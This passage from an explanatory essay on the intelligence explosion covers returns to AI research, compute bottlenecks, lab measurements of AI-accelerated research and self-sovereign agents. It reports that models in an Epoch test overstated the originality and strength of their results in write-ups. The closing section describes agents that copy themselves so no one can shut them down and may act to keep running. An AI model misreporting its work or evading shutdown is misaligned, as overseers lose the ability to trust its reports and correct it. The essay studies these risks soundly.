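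Thorstad later raised two objections to Chalmers's use of Turing as an example. The first is that Turing is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. High returns in 1940 don't show that returns would still be high after forty generations of improvement. The second is that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. And if we measure design ability by what people design, the gap between Turing and the average person was not small.

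Both objections seem right. They leave the proportionality thesis without support but don't show that it is false, and Chalmers could still be right about the range of intelligence just above ours.

Chollet argues in his essay that the thesis is false. He writes that no individual human can build an AI more intelligent than themselves, because that takes a civilization, with its books, computers and accumulated science. A superhuman AI would, in his view, be one more individual, so it could not design its successor alone either. Jebari and Lundborg make a similar distinction in *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) between an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with the help of tools. If AI research depends mainly on techne, a more intelligent individual might not speed it up much.

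This is the same gap as in Good's definition. Yudkowsky replies that single agents do sometimes beat the combined effort of humanity. People studied Go for centuries, with books, schools and many players working in parallel, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed their play in three days. He also cites an online chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together, led by four chess masters. He suggests that people are bad at combining their thinking because speech is slow.

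The Go example refutes a general rule that no single system can outdo civilization. The Kasparov game is weaker evidence, because thousands of people can't usefully divide up one chess move the way they can divide up the work of building an AI system, where some make the chips, others collect data and others test the results.

Chollet also argues that intelligence can't be what limits us, because people with very high IQs don't take over the world or solve every great problem. Yudkowsky replies that all humans have nearly the same brain, and that by Chollet's reasoning the limits of the cleverest chimpanzees would imply that no human can reach the Moon. This is a good reply to anyone who takes human geniuses as an upper limit. The comparison is evidence that a large difference in minds can make a large difference in what they achieve, but not that a mind slightly better than ours would be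 slightly better than a whole research community at making an even better mind.

An AI system can also be copied, which might matter more than its intelligence. *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) replies to Thorstad and other sceptics with a model in which research effort grows roughly in step with the number of AI researchers. In an online discussion of the paper, Kirk-Giannini imagines a talented engineer, Ava, and a machine that duplicates her. A company that hires more engineers soon runs out of good ones, but every copy of Ava is as good as the original. A critic in the discussion thought a firm staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. The critic is probably right about large numbers of copies, but even a few thousand could make up for a considerable lack of intelligence. This version of the argument requires a society of machines to outdo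 a society of people, which is closer to how research works.

### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Even a much better designer may find each improvement harder than the last. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves.

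He is right about that, but harder ideas don't necessarily mean slower progress. Suppose the first doubling of an AI system's capability takes a year, and every doubling also doubles the pace of research. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third just under seven. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Ideas get harder in both cases, but progress speeds up in the first and slows down in the second. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats diminishing returns as the obstacle that an explosion has to overcome. Whether it can depends on how quickly the research needed for each doubling grows compared with the pace of research, which researchers can try to measure.

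A bottleneck instead limits how much faster a project can go. Suppose a project takes nine days of thinking and coding and one day of waiting for an experiment to run. Infinitely fast researchers would still need one day, and only a faster experiment could shorten that. Chollet told the AI Podcast that this usually happens to self-improving systems, because tweaking one part makes another part the bottleneck.

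Computing power is the most likely bottleneck for AI research. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), much depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If harder thinking lets researchers run fewer or smaller experiments, adding more AI researchers will keep speeding up progress. But if every result needs a fixed amount of computing, however clever the researcher, the acceleration will die out for lack of hardware.

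Thorstad writes that a single bottleneck could halt an explosion, but in his own example the bottleneck limits the speed-up to tenfold. That would still fit a decade of AI research at the present pace into one year, which many people would call an explosion. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, progress might go fifty times faster, since they would choose cheaper experiments. This is only a guess, but it illustrates how progress could speed up dramatically despite a bottleneck.

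Physical limits are the most certain of these obstacles and the least informative. Transistors in the best chips are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, factories cost billions of dollars, and chips overheat if too much power goes through them. No growth process can escape these limits forever. But the laws of physics don't cap intelligence just above the level of the human brain, which has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. Limits on what factories can make this decade could still easily constrain a process of 49 generations before it got very far.

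### Does repeated improvement imply speed?

The proportionality thesis does not specify how long each generation takes. If each generation is 10 per cent better than the last and takes two years, a hundredfold gain requires 49 generations, or 98 years. If each generation also takes 10 per cent longer than the last, perhaps because better systems need more testing, the same gain takes more than 2,000 years.

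Speed requires a second argument, which Chalmers calls the *speed explosion*. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of a designer's work, and that the designers are programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. The total approaches four years, by which time infinitely many doublings would have taken place if physics allowed it. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave this version in 1996.

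Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Machines might think faster and faster without having better ideas, or have better and better ideas at a steady pace. The two are most powerful together, but the speed explosion works only if the whole cycle gets faster. If each generation needs a three-month training run, even clever designers will have to wait three months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth can head for infinity at a finite date only if the time per generation falls rapidly towards zero. Growth could also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at any finite date, as in a series that starts with gains of 10, 20 and then 40 per cent, each taking two years. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, also notes that a larger gain in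 one generation need not shorten the next.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to get speed by another route in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He divides the effort applied to improving a system, which he calls "optimization power", by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Once the system does its own research, optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence, $I$. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though possibly quite slowly. If recalcitrance falls as $1/I$, the growth rate becomes proportional to $I^2$ and $I$ reaches infinity on a finite date, much like von Foerster's population curve.

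Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall because, he argued, computing capacity had doubled about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that effort was far from constant, given the eighteenfold fall in research productivity, and that computing capacity isn't intelligence. These objections seem decisive against Bostrom's use of Moore's law. Recalcitrance might still fall for another reason, such as one big software insight, but Thorstad is right that Bostrom gives no evidence that such an insight remains to be found.

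### Possible, soon, or abrupt

People often credit the argument with three conclusions that need quite different amounts of support.

Showing that superhuman AI is *possible* requires only Chalmers's first two premises, without the dates. These say that there is some way to make human-level AI and some way to extend it. Proportionality doesn't matter, because one improvement past the best human is enough, and people could make that improvement themselves. Thorstad's objections don't apply to this conclusion, and he doesn't intend them to.

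The claim that superhuman AI will come *soon after* human-level AI also depends on timing. For AI+, the method has to be quick to extend, and engineers need the chips and money to extend it. For AI++, proportionality has to hold over many generations, and those generations have to be short enough for AI++ to arrive "within decades", as Chalmers puts it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level machine intelligence. Two years is much shorter than the period Chalmers had in mind, so one can reject the idea that growth will come that quickly and still accept his conclusion.

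The claim that an intelligence explosion would arrive *abruptly* needs the most assumptions. Besides the earlier premises, it requires that successive generations of AI come faster or bring larger gains, and that no bottleneck lasts long. Even exponential growth may be too slow. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which leaves time for governments and competitors to react. He also argues that growth on this scale is an extraordinary claim, and that its defenders need correspondingly strong evidence. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that models will become central to building their successors, but expects friction throughout the process to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

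Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply that critics have attacked the strongest version of the hypothesis. They also defend a weaker version, which they think is far easier to support and nearly as worrying. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety. This seems the most reasonable reading of the exchange. Thorstad has shown that nobody has made a good philosophical case for a thousandfold explosion. A tenfold explosion would need far fewer generations, and most of his objections are weaker against it.

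### The chess engine

Chess is a useful check on the argument because machines have long been superhuman at it. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997, and modern engines are far stronger. But Deep Blue surpassed people only at chess and couldn't design anything, so Good's third step, in which the machine designs a better one, never applied to it. Engines kept improving because people wrote better software and bought faster hardware. In Chalmers's terms, chess strength is an $H$ without a $G$, because increasing it doesn't make the next increase any easier.

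AlphaGo Zero comes closer to a real self-improvement loop. It learned by playing against itself, so as it got stronger, its opponent did too, and it had better games to learn from. It improved very abruptly. But the loop improved only its ability to play Go, and the learning method stayed as its human designers had written it. So a machine can abruptly become superhuman without any machine designing a better one, and a sudden jump in some ability is poor evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun.

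Language models differ greatly from chess engines in this respect because they program well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company, while developing successive models, moved from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write entire files. Programming is only part of designing an AI system, but it is the sort of capacity Chalmers suggested for $G$.

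## How strong the feedback must be, and what has been measured

An AI system that programs well can help to build a successor that programs better. Whether such a loop fades, keeps a steady pace or runs away depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. The simplest model makes the growth of a capability $I$ depend only on how much of it there already is:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I^p$$

The exponent $p$ sets the strength of the feedback. Suppose $I$ starts at 1 and time runs in arbitrary units.

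If $p = 0.5$, the solution is $I = (1 + t/2)^2$, and capability reaches 36 at $t = 10$. It never stops rising, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If $p = 1$, growth is exponential. Capability reaches about 22,000 at $t = 10$, and every doubling takes the same time. If $p = 1.5$, then $I = 1/(1 - t/2)^2$, which reaches infinity at $t = 2$, and each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Only this third case is runaway growth, the same kind as in von Foerster's population curve.

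The three cases look similar at the start. At $t = 0.5$ the values are 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78, so a 10 per cent error in measuring capability could make the first curve look like the second, or the second like the third. A short run of data on AI progress therefore can't show which kind of growth is under way.

### Returns to research

People who study AI progress usually use another number, the *returns to research*, or $r$, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much useful work a program gets out of a given amount of computing power. If a company has put 1,000 researcher-years into its software and adds another 1,000, efficiency rises 2.3-fold when $r$ is 1.2 and 1.6-fold when $r$ is 0.7.

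Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort per month doubles as well. But the next doubling also needs more effort. By the definition of $r$, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$ for every doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new effort as the last. That effort arrives twice as fast, so the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

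$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

For $r = 1.2$ the factor is about 0.89, and for $r = 0.7$ it is about 1.35. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take about six years at $r = 1.2$, ten years at $r = 1$, and more than fifty years at $r = 0.7$. At $r = 1.2$ the formula reaches infinity after a little over nine years.

The two numbers are related by $p = 2 - 1/r$, so the three curves above correspond to $r$ of two-thirds, 1 and 2. Runaway growth requires $r$ above 1, but that alone doesn't make it quick. If the first doubling took ten years instead of one, each later doubling would also take ten times as long.

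The calculation assumes that AI does every part of the research, but as long as people do some of it, total effort grows more slowly than software efficiency. The calculation also assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done, though some will duplicate one another's work. It holds $r$ constant, even though the easy improvements may run out and software must reach some limit, and it ignores time spent waiting for experiments. Only the assumption of a fixed stock of chips makes the loop look weaker than it might be, since companies keep buying more.

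### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate $r$ from historical data. If the efficiency of some kind of software doubled six times while cumulative effort on it doubled five times, $r$ was 1.2 over that period. Efficiency is easier to measure than effort, because researchers can check how much less computing a new program needs to match an old one. They have to estimate effort from head counts or spending, which are poor measures of how skilled the people were or what other resources they had.

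Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from such evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. The paper was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In a companion Forethought study, Davidson and Houlden simulated the loop with computing power held fixed. Their model has three main inputs: how much research speeds up when full automation arrives, the value of $r$, and how far software can improve before it hits a limit. They varied $r$ from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. When $r$ is 0.4, the second doubling takes almost three times as long as the first, and when $r$ is 3.6, it takes about 0.6 times as long.

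So the range includes both a loop that dies out and one that keeps accelerating, and it depends partly on judgement. Davidson and Houlden estimated a probability of about 60 per cent that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten years into one.

The historical method is also confounded, because computing power for experiments grew along with research teams, and the record doesn't show which of the two produced the gains. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the possible effect with rough figures for an AI company. According to the forum's automatic summary, computing grew at a rate of 1.3, labour at 0.85 and software at 1.1, and computing accounts for about two-thirds of research output. Weighting the inputs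 accordingly gives combined growth of 1.15, and dividing software's 1.1 by that gives an $r$ of about 0.96.

That figure applies when both inputs grow. If the chips stay fixed and only labour grows, which has a third of the weight, the effective return falls to about 0.32. Each doubling would then take more than four times as long as the last. For the loop to run away, $r$ would have to exceed 3, which is close to the top of the range Davidson and Houlden used. The weight on computing is therefore as important as $r$, and the evidence for that weight is no better.

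### Can thinking replace experiments?

Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another by the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$. A standard formula for research output $R$, with labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $K$, is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Both inputs start at 1 and matter equally. The table gives research output when labour grows and computing power doesn't.

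| $\sigma$ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If $\sigma$ is above 1, enough AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is exactly 1, the shortage reduces the return by a fixed proportion, as in the forum post. If it is below 1, the shortage caps the speed of research whatever the value of $r$, so the first hundred thousand AI researchers might speed it up a good deal while the next million would add little.

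Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their two models gave opposite answers. In the baseline model, computing and labour are strong substitutes, so chips wouldn't hold the loop back. The alternative model accounts for the growing amount of computing needed to run experiments at the scale of the largest AI systems, which means a given budget covers fewer of them. In that model $\sigma$ is about zero, as in the last row of the table.

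The disagreement is about whether researchers can trust small experiments. The first model is closer to the truth if techniques that work on small AI systems nearly always work on large ones, and the second is closer if many of them fail at larger scale. Whitfill and Wu had very little data, from four companies over a decade, and had to construct their measures of research computing and wages from incomplete records. Their result is therefore better evidence that the question is open than that either model is right.

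Two papers from autumn 2026 make the models more realistic but don't settle the value of $\sigma$. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates two feedback loops. In the first, existing algorithms affect how easily researchers find new ones. In the second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, which lets them contribute more to the research. A shortage of human labour, or of computing power for experiments or for running the AI researchers, can weaken the second loop. A shortage of data or computing power for training can slow the rise in capability.

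*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* deals with tasks that only people can do. Making AI researchers cheaper and more numerous doesn't help with these tasks. Their share has to shrink, which takes more capable AI. In the model, better technology has two separate effects. It increases the AI labour each chip supplies and reduces the number of tasks that still need a person. This corrects a weakness in the simple version of $r$, which treats a doubling of efficiency only as a doubling of researchers. But the paper leaves out the computing used for experiments, so its conditions for an explosion may be too easy to meet.

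OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own research, gives some indirect evidence on the scarcity of chips. On 7 August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments, after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing used for Astra-class work fell by 59 per cent in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing, so researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for the chips. That fits the view that computing limits their work, but it doesn't give a value for $\sigma$, because a company can be short of chips and still replace some experiments with thought.

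One experiment proposed in the forum post would test this directly by randomly assigning research teams different computing budgets and comparing what they achieve. Another would isolate how much of the past gain in efficiency came from better training data. Until someone runs trials like these, estimates of the bottleneck will depend heavily on the estimator's choice of model.

### How much of the research AI does

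In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing the share of its AI research that its model Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the computing power goes. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the research in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by the time people spend on them, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

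The work left to people limits how much automation can speed up research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 99 per cent it would go a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks, which are probably the hardest to automate. The August figure shows that full automation, which the formula for $r$ assumes, was still far off but getting closer quickly. It gives no information about $r$, because it measures the inputs to research, not its outputs. Anthropic's third measurement could eventually help with the dispute over bottlenecks, if several companies published the same measurement for several years.

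OpenAI instead measures how often its agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. Its second *Research acceleration* report, "The jagged frontier", came out on 18 November 2026. According to The Rundown AI, in October agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the improvement may come from people learning which tasks to hand over.

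In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for each day of human work, and by October the average was 5.7 per researcher. But an hour of agent time may produce nothing useful. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what agents wrote. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but the company's computing supply had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents.

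Perhaps the most relevant evidence in the November report comes from interviews. Researchers complained of "AI slop" and of the agents' poor research judgement, and said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped to produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If that is right, AI has begun to contribute ideas as well as labour. Interviews are a weak measure of how much, though, because researchers may not know where an idea started.

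Counts of code are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated what this would imply under standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The gain is far less than eightfold because writing code is only part of the job. The result also assumes that new code is as good and as concise as old code, but agents can write more lines than necessary. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

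### METR's visit to Anthropic

METR has come closest to measuring the output of the loop. Its staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They had survey results and internal data on models, computing and staffing, and they interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace.

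METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Progress was measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two explanations that METR considered for the drop. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

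METR was confident that faster growth in training computing didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR had no comparison group that worked without AI, so the estimate is a judgement rather than an experimental result. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before, a broader claim than METR's. Progress may be much faster on tasks with clear answers than on research with vague goals.

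Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material.

A doubling in the pace of progress doesn't show that $r$ is above 1. When a company first puts AI to work on its research, total effort jumps and progress speeds up whatever $r$ is. The speedup then fades if $r$ is 0.7, because the next improvements get harder to find, but the pace keeps rising if $r$ is 1.2. To distinguish these cases, researchers need several more doublings and a record of the effort and computing that went into each.

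Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives most weight to another of METR's findings, that there were no visible bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. He infers from a simple extrapolation that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) may be less than a year away. The finding is evidence against a low $r$ or a $\sigma$ near zero, but METR looked only about a year ahead, and a bottleneck may not be visible until the work around it speeds up. OpenAI similarly expects that, in its own research, computing will become a tighter limit and the least automatable tasks will take a growing share of people's effort.

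### Can AI make discoveries by itself?

The formula for $r$ applies fully only when AI can carry out research from start to finish. The CORE-Bench benchmark tests whether AI systems can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, which is easier than finding a new result. Anthropic noted in June 2026 that their success rate had risen from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

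*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of discovery by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch chose a recent human invention, a training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It gave two models that had never seen the technique 3,000 hours of chip time each, cut them off from the internet, and asked each to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. The test covers the whole process, from having an idea to running experiments and deciding what to try next.

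OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. However, its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch compared the two methods at equal running times. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods the model already had. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups made the results look stronger and more original than they were.

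Epoch also tried newer models that had probably been trained on the original paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly recreating the human technique, though its output didn't mention this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither fully solved the task, so implementing an idea was difficult as well as coming up with one.

This is one task built around one paper, and the two models that had not seen it were no longer the best available when Epoch reported the results, so it can't show how often newer systems would succeed on other tasks. It still shows why counting AI researchers as if they were people can mislead. If a person has to check every result for inflated claims, human labour limits the feedback loop even when AI runs all the experiments. In the table's terms, adding AI labour then runs into a ceiling.

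Models have similar problems with ordinary research work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) finds the same gap in company data by comparing two measures of the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. An extrapolation from benchmarks put it at 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes that Naam derives from OpenAI's internal data.

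The 12-minute figure may understate what the agents can do. Some of the tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, and a modest number of these would keep success below 80 per cent at almost any task length. Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies whose data he uses. Even so, reliability matters a great deal in a loop that runs without people. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time and nobody corrects errors, a ten-step project succeeds about 11 per cent of the time.

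### What the capability curves show

If runaway feedback had already begun, measures of AI capability should rise more and more steeply. Epoch AI tested this by fitting several curves to four such measures and checking how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, showed clear acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. A pair of straight lines with a break between them fitted those three best. Hyperbolic curves, which reach infinity on a specific date, did less well.

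Two straight lines suggest a single step up in pace. Epoch links the step to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One good invention would produce that pattern without any feedback. But if AI has sped up research only since late 2025, there has hardly been time for a hyperbola to look different from a straight line, as the early values of the three growth curves illustrate.

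According to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, five points above the previous record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this one release added a little over four months' progress. These figures can't be converted into $r$ because a point on the index isn't a doubling of software efficiency. The gains also reflect larger training budgets, which $r$ is defined to exclude.

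A cleaner measure may be a company's *pretraining loss*, which is how badly its model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published a curve of its loss over time in November 2026, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's. Loss falls over time at both companies. Because loss usually falls predictably as computing increases, an outsider who knew the computing behind each point could work out how much of the fall came from better software. Estimating $r$ would also require a measure of research effort. And pretraining loss doesn't reflect what models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where they get much of their skill at programming and science.

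### Nordhaus's tests

Runaway progress in AI research might also show up in the wider economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed ways to check for this. He took growth of about 20 per cent a year as a rough marker of an economic singularity. At that rate an economy doubles in less than four years.

Nordhaus's argument also depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between information technology and the rest of the economy. Computing has become cheaper very quickly, but if people still need the same amounts of food, housing and labour to go with it, computing becomes a shrinking share of their spending, and slow-growing sectors hold back overall growth. If information can easily replace other inputs, growth accelerates as computing takes over more of production. Signs of this acceleration should appear well before growth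 reaches 20 per cent. Productivity should grow faster and faster, owners of capital should receive a rising share of income, information technology should make up more of the capital stock, and wages should eventually rise quickly too. Nordhaus found that most of his tests pointed away from a singularity, and that the trends in its favour were so slow that it would be many decades away.

Axios reported on 25 November 2026 that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, helped by investment in AI. That is fast for a rich country, but at that rate the economy would take more than 16 years to double. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour was only 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, a rise at the low end of the range for the past two years. The economy therefore fails Nordhaus's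 central test, which is accelerating productivity.

Data on the division of income fit Nordhaus's model better. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. This year's share could be the first below half since records began in 1929. Nordhaus's model predicts a falling share, but the share could have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI, and the rest of national income includes business taxes and the earnings of the self-employed as well as returns to capital. The investment boom is probably also raising information technology's share of the capital stock, but investment comes before any return on it and would look the same if the returns turned out to be poor.

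These economic measures would lag behind changes in AI research. A company's researchers can use a better model the day it is ready, but a hospital or a builder may need years to reorganise around it. AI research could therefore become several times faster while national productivity still grew at 2 per cent.

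## Self-directed AI and what a blockchain adds to it

The AI systems that speed up research at Anthropic and OpenAI work on tasks that people choose, using chips that the companies control. The agents in the story of Zoe have no owner. Writers call both kinds of system "autonomous", a word that covers at least four different things:

- working without supervision, so that nobody has to approve each step
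- choosing goals, as well as the means of reaching them
- owning resources, in the sense of controlling money or property and being able to spend it
- having no owner who can end the operation.

These often come apart, as five cases show.

| | Works without supervision | Chooses its own goals | Owns resources | No owner can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer worm | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bitcoin | Yes, by fixed rules | No | In a sense | Yes |
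| Charitable trust | No, trustees run it | No | Yes, through its trustees | Mostly |
| Company's coding agent | Yes, often for hours | No | No | No |
| Self-funding trading bot | Yes | No | Depends who has the key | Depends who controls the server |

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Vitalik Buterin (2014), in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, gave the computer virus as an example of an autonomous agent, because it can survive even if no human knows it exists. But a worm has no money, and it runs on computing power it takes from people.

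Bitcoin has no owner or manager, and its software pays the people who maintain the network in coins that it issues. Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, counted those coins as a kind of internal capital. He also described an episode from 2013 that shows a few people could still steer the system. One version of the software accepted a block that another version rejected, and the record split into two branches. The operators of the largest groups of miners met in an online chat and agreed to abandon the branch that was ahead. Six hours later the other branch had overtaken it.

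Lawyers have been setting up property with no ordinary owner for centuries, without cryptography. A charitable trust, for example, needs people for all its work, and its founder fixes its purpose, but the founder normally can't take the money back and the trustees can't spend it on themselves. A court can usually change the purpose if it becomes impossible to carry out. A trust is harder for its founder to end than a trading bot is for a developer who kept a copy of its key. Another bot with the same code could be out of its developer's reach, because ownership depends on who has the key and who pays for the server.

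None of the five chooses its own goals. A coding agent told to fix a bug decides which files to read and which tests to write, but not whether the bug is worth fixing. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) goes further, claiming that machines have no intrinsic motivation or drive to survive, so someone outside must specify their goals. That describes how people use today's agents well enough, but an agent might still act to keep itself running, since survival may help with whatever goal it has.

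### The self-sovereign agent

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that gets and spends the resources it needs to keep operating, and that plans and acts online without continuing human involvement. It has four properties:

- *Operational independence*: it uses tools, runs programs and deals with other services without real-time oversight.
- *Resource autonomy*: it earns and manages enough money or computing to do without a fixed sponsor.
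- *Persistence*: it can move, copy or restart itself elsewhere, so no single actor can easily shut it down.
- *Adaptive capability*: it changes its strategies or tools to keep performing as conditions change.

The four levels add these properties one at a time. A level 1 agent can carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and money. At level 2 the agent can also pay its own costs, at level 3 it can copy itself to other hosts, and at level 4 it can revise its own code and strategies. Qu and colleagues think the techniques for each level already exist separately, but admit reliable self-modification is still unsolved, because a change that helps with one task can damage performance on others.

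Three of the properties correspond closely to working without supervision, owning resources and having no owner who can end the operation. Adaptive capability covers only the choice of means, not of goals. Qu and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that never rewrite the high-level objective their developers set, such as long-term survival or steady revenue. They do this to keep the analysis manageable, and they warn that agents with changing goals would raise quite different safety problems. They also assume that language models will go on following instructions, since most existing agent systems would collapse otherwise. The name "self-sovereign" is slightly misleading, because even a level 4 agent follows instructions from someone else, possibly someone who died years ago.

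### Does an intelligence explosion need self-direction?

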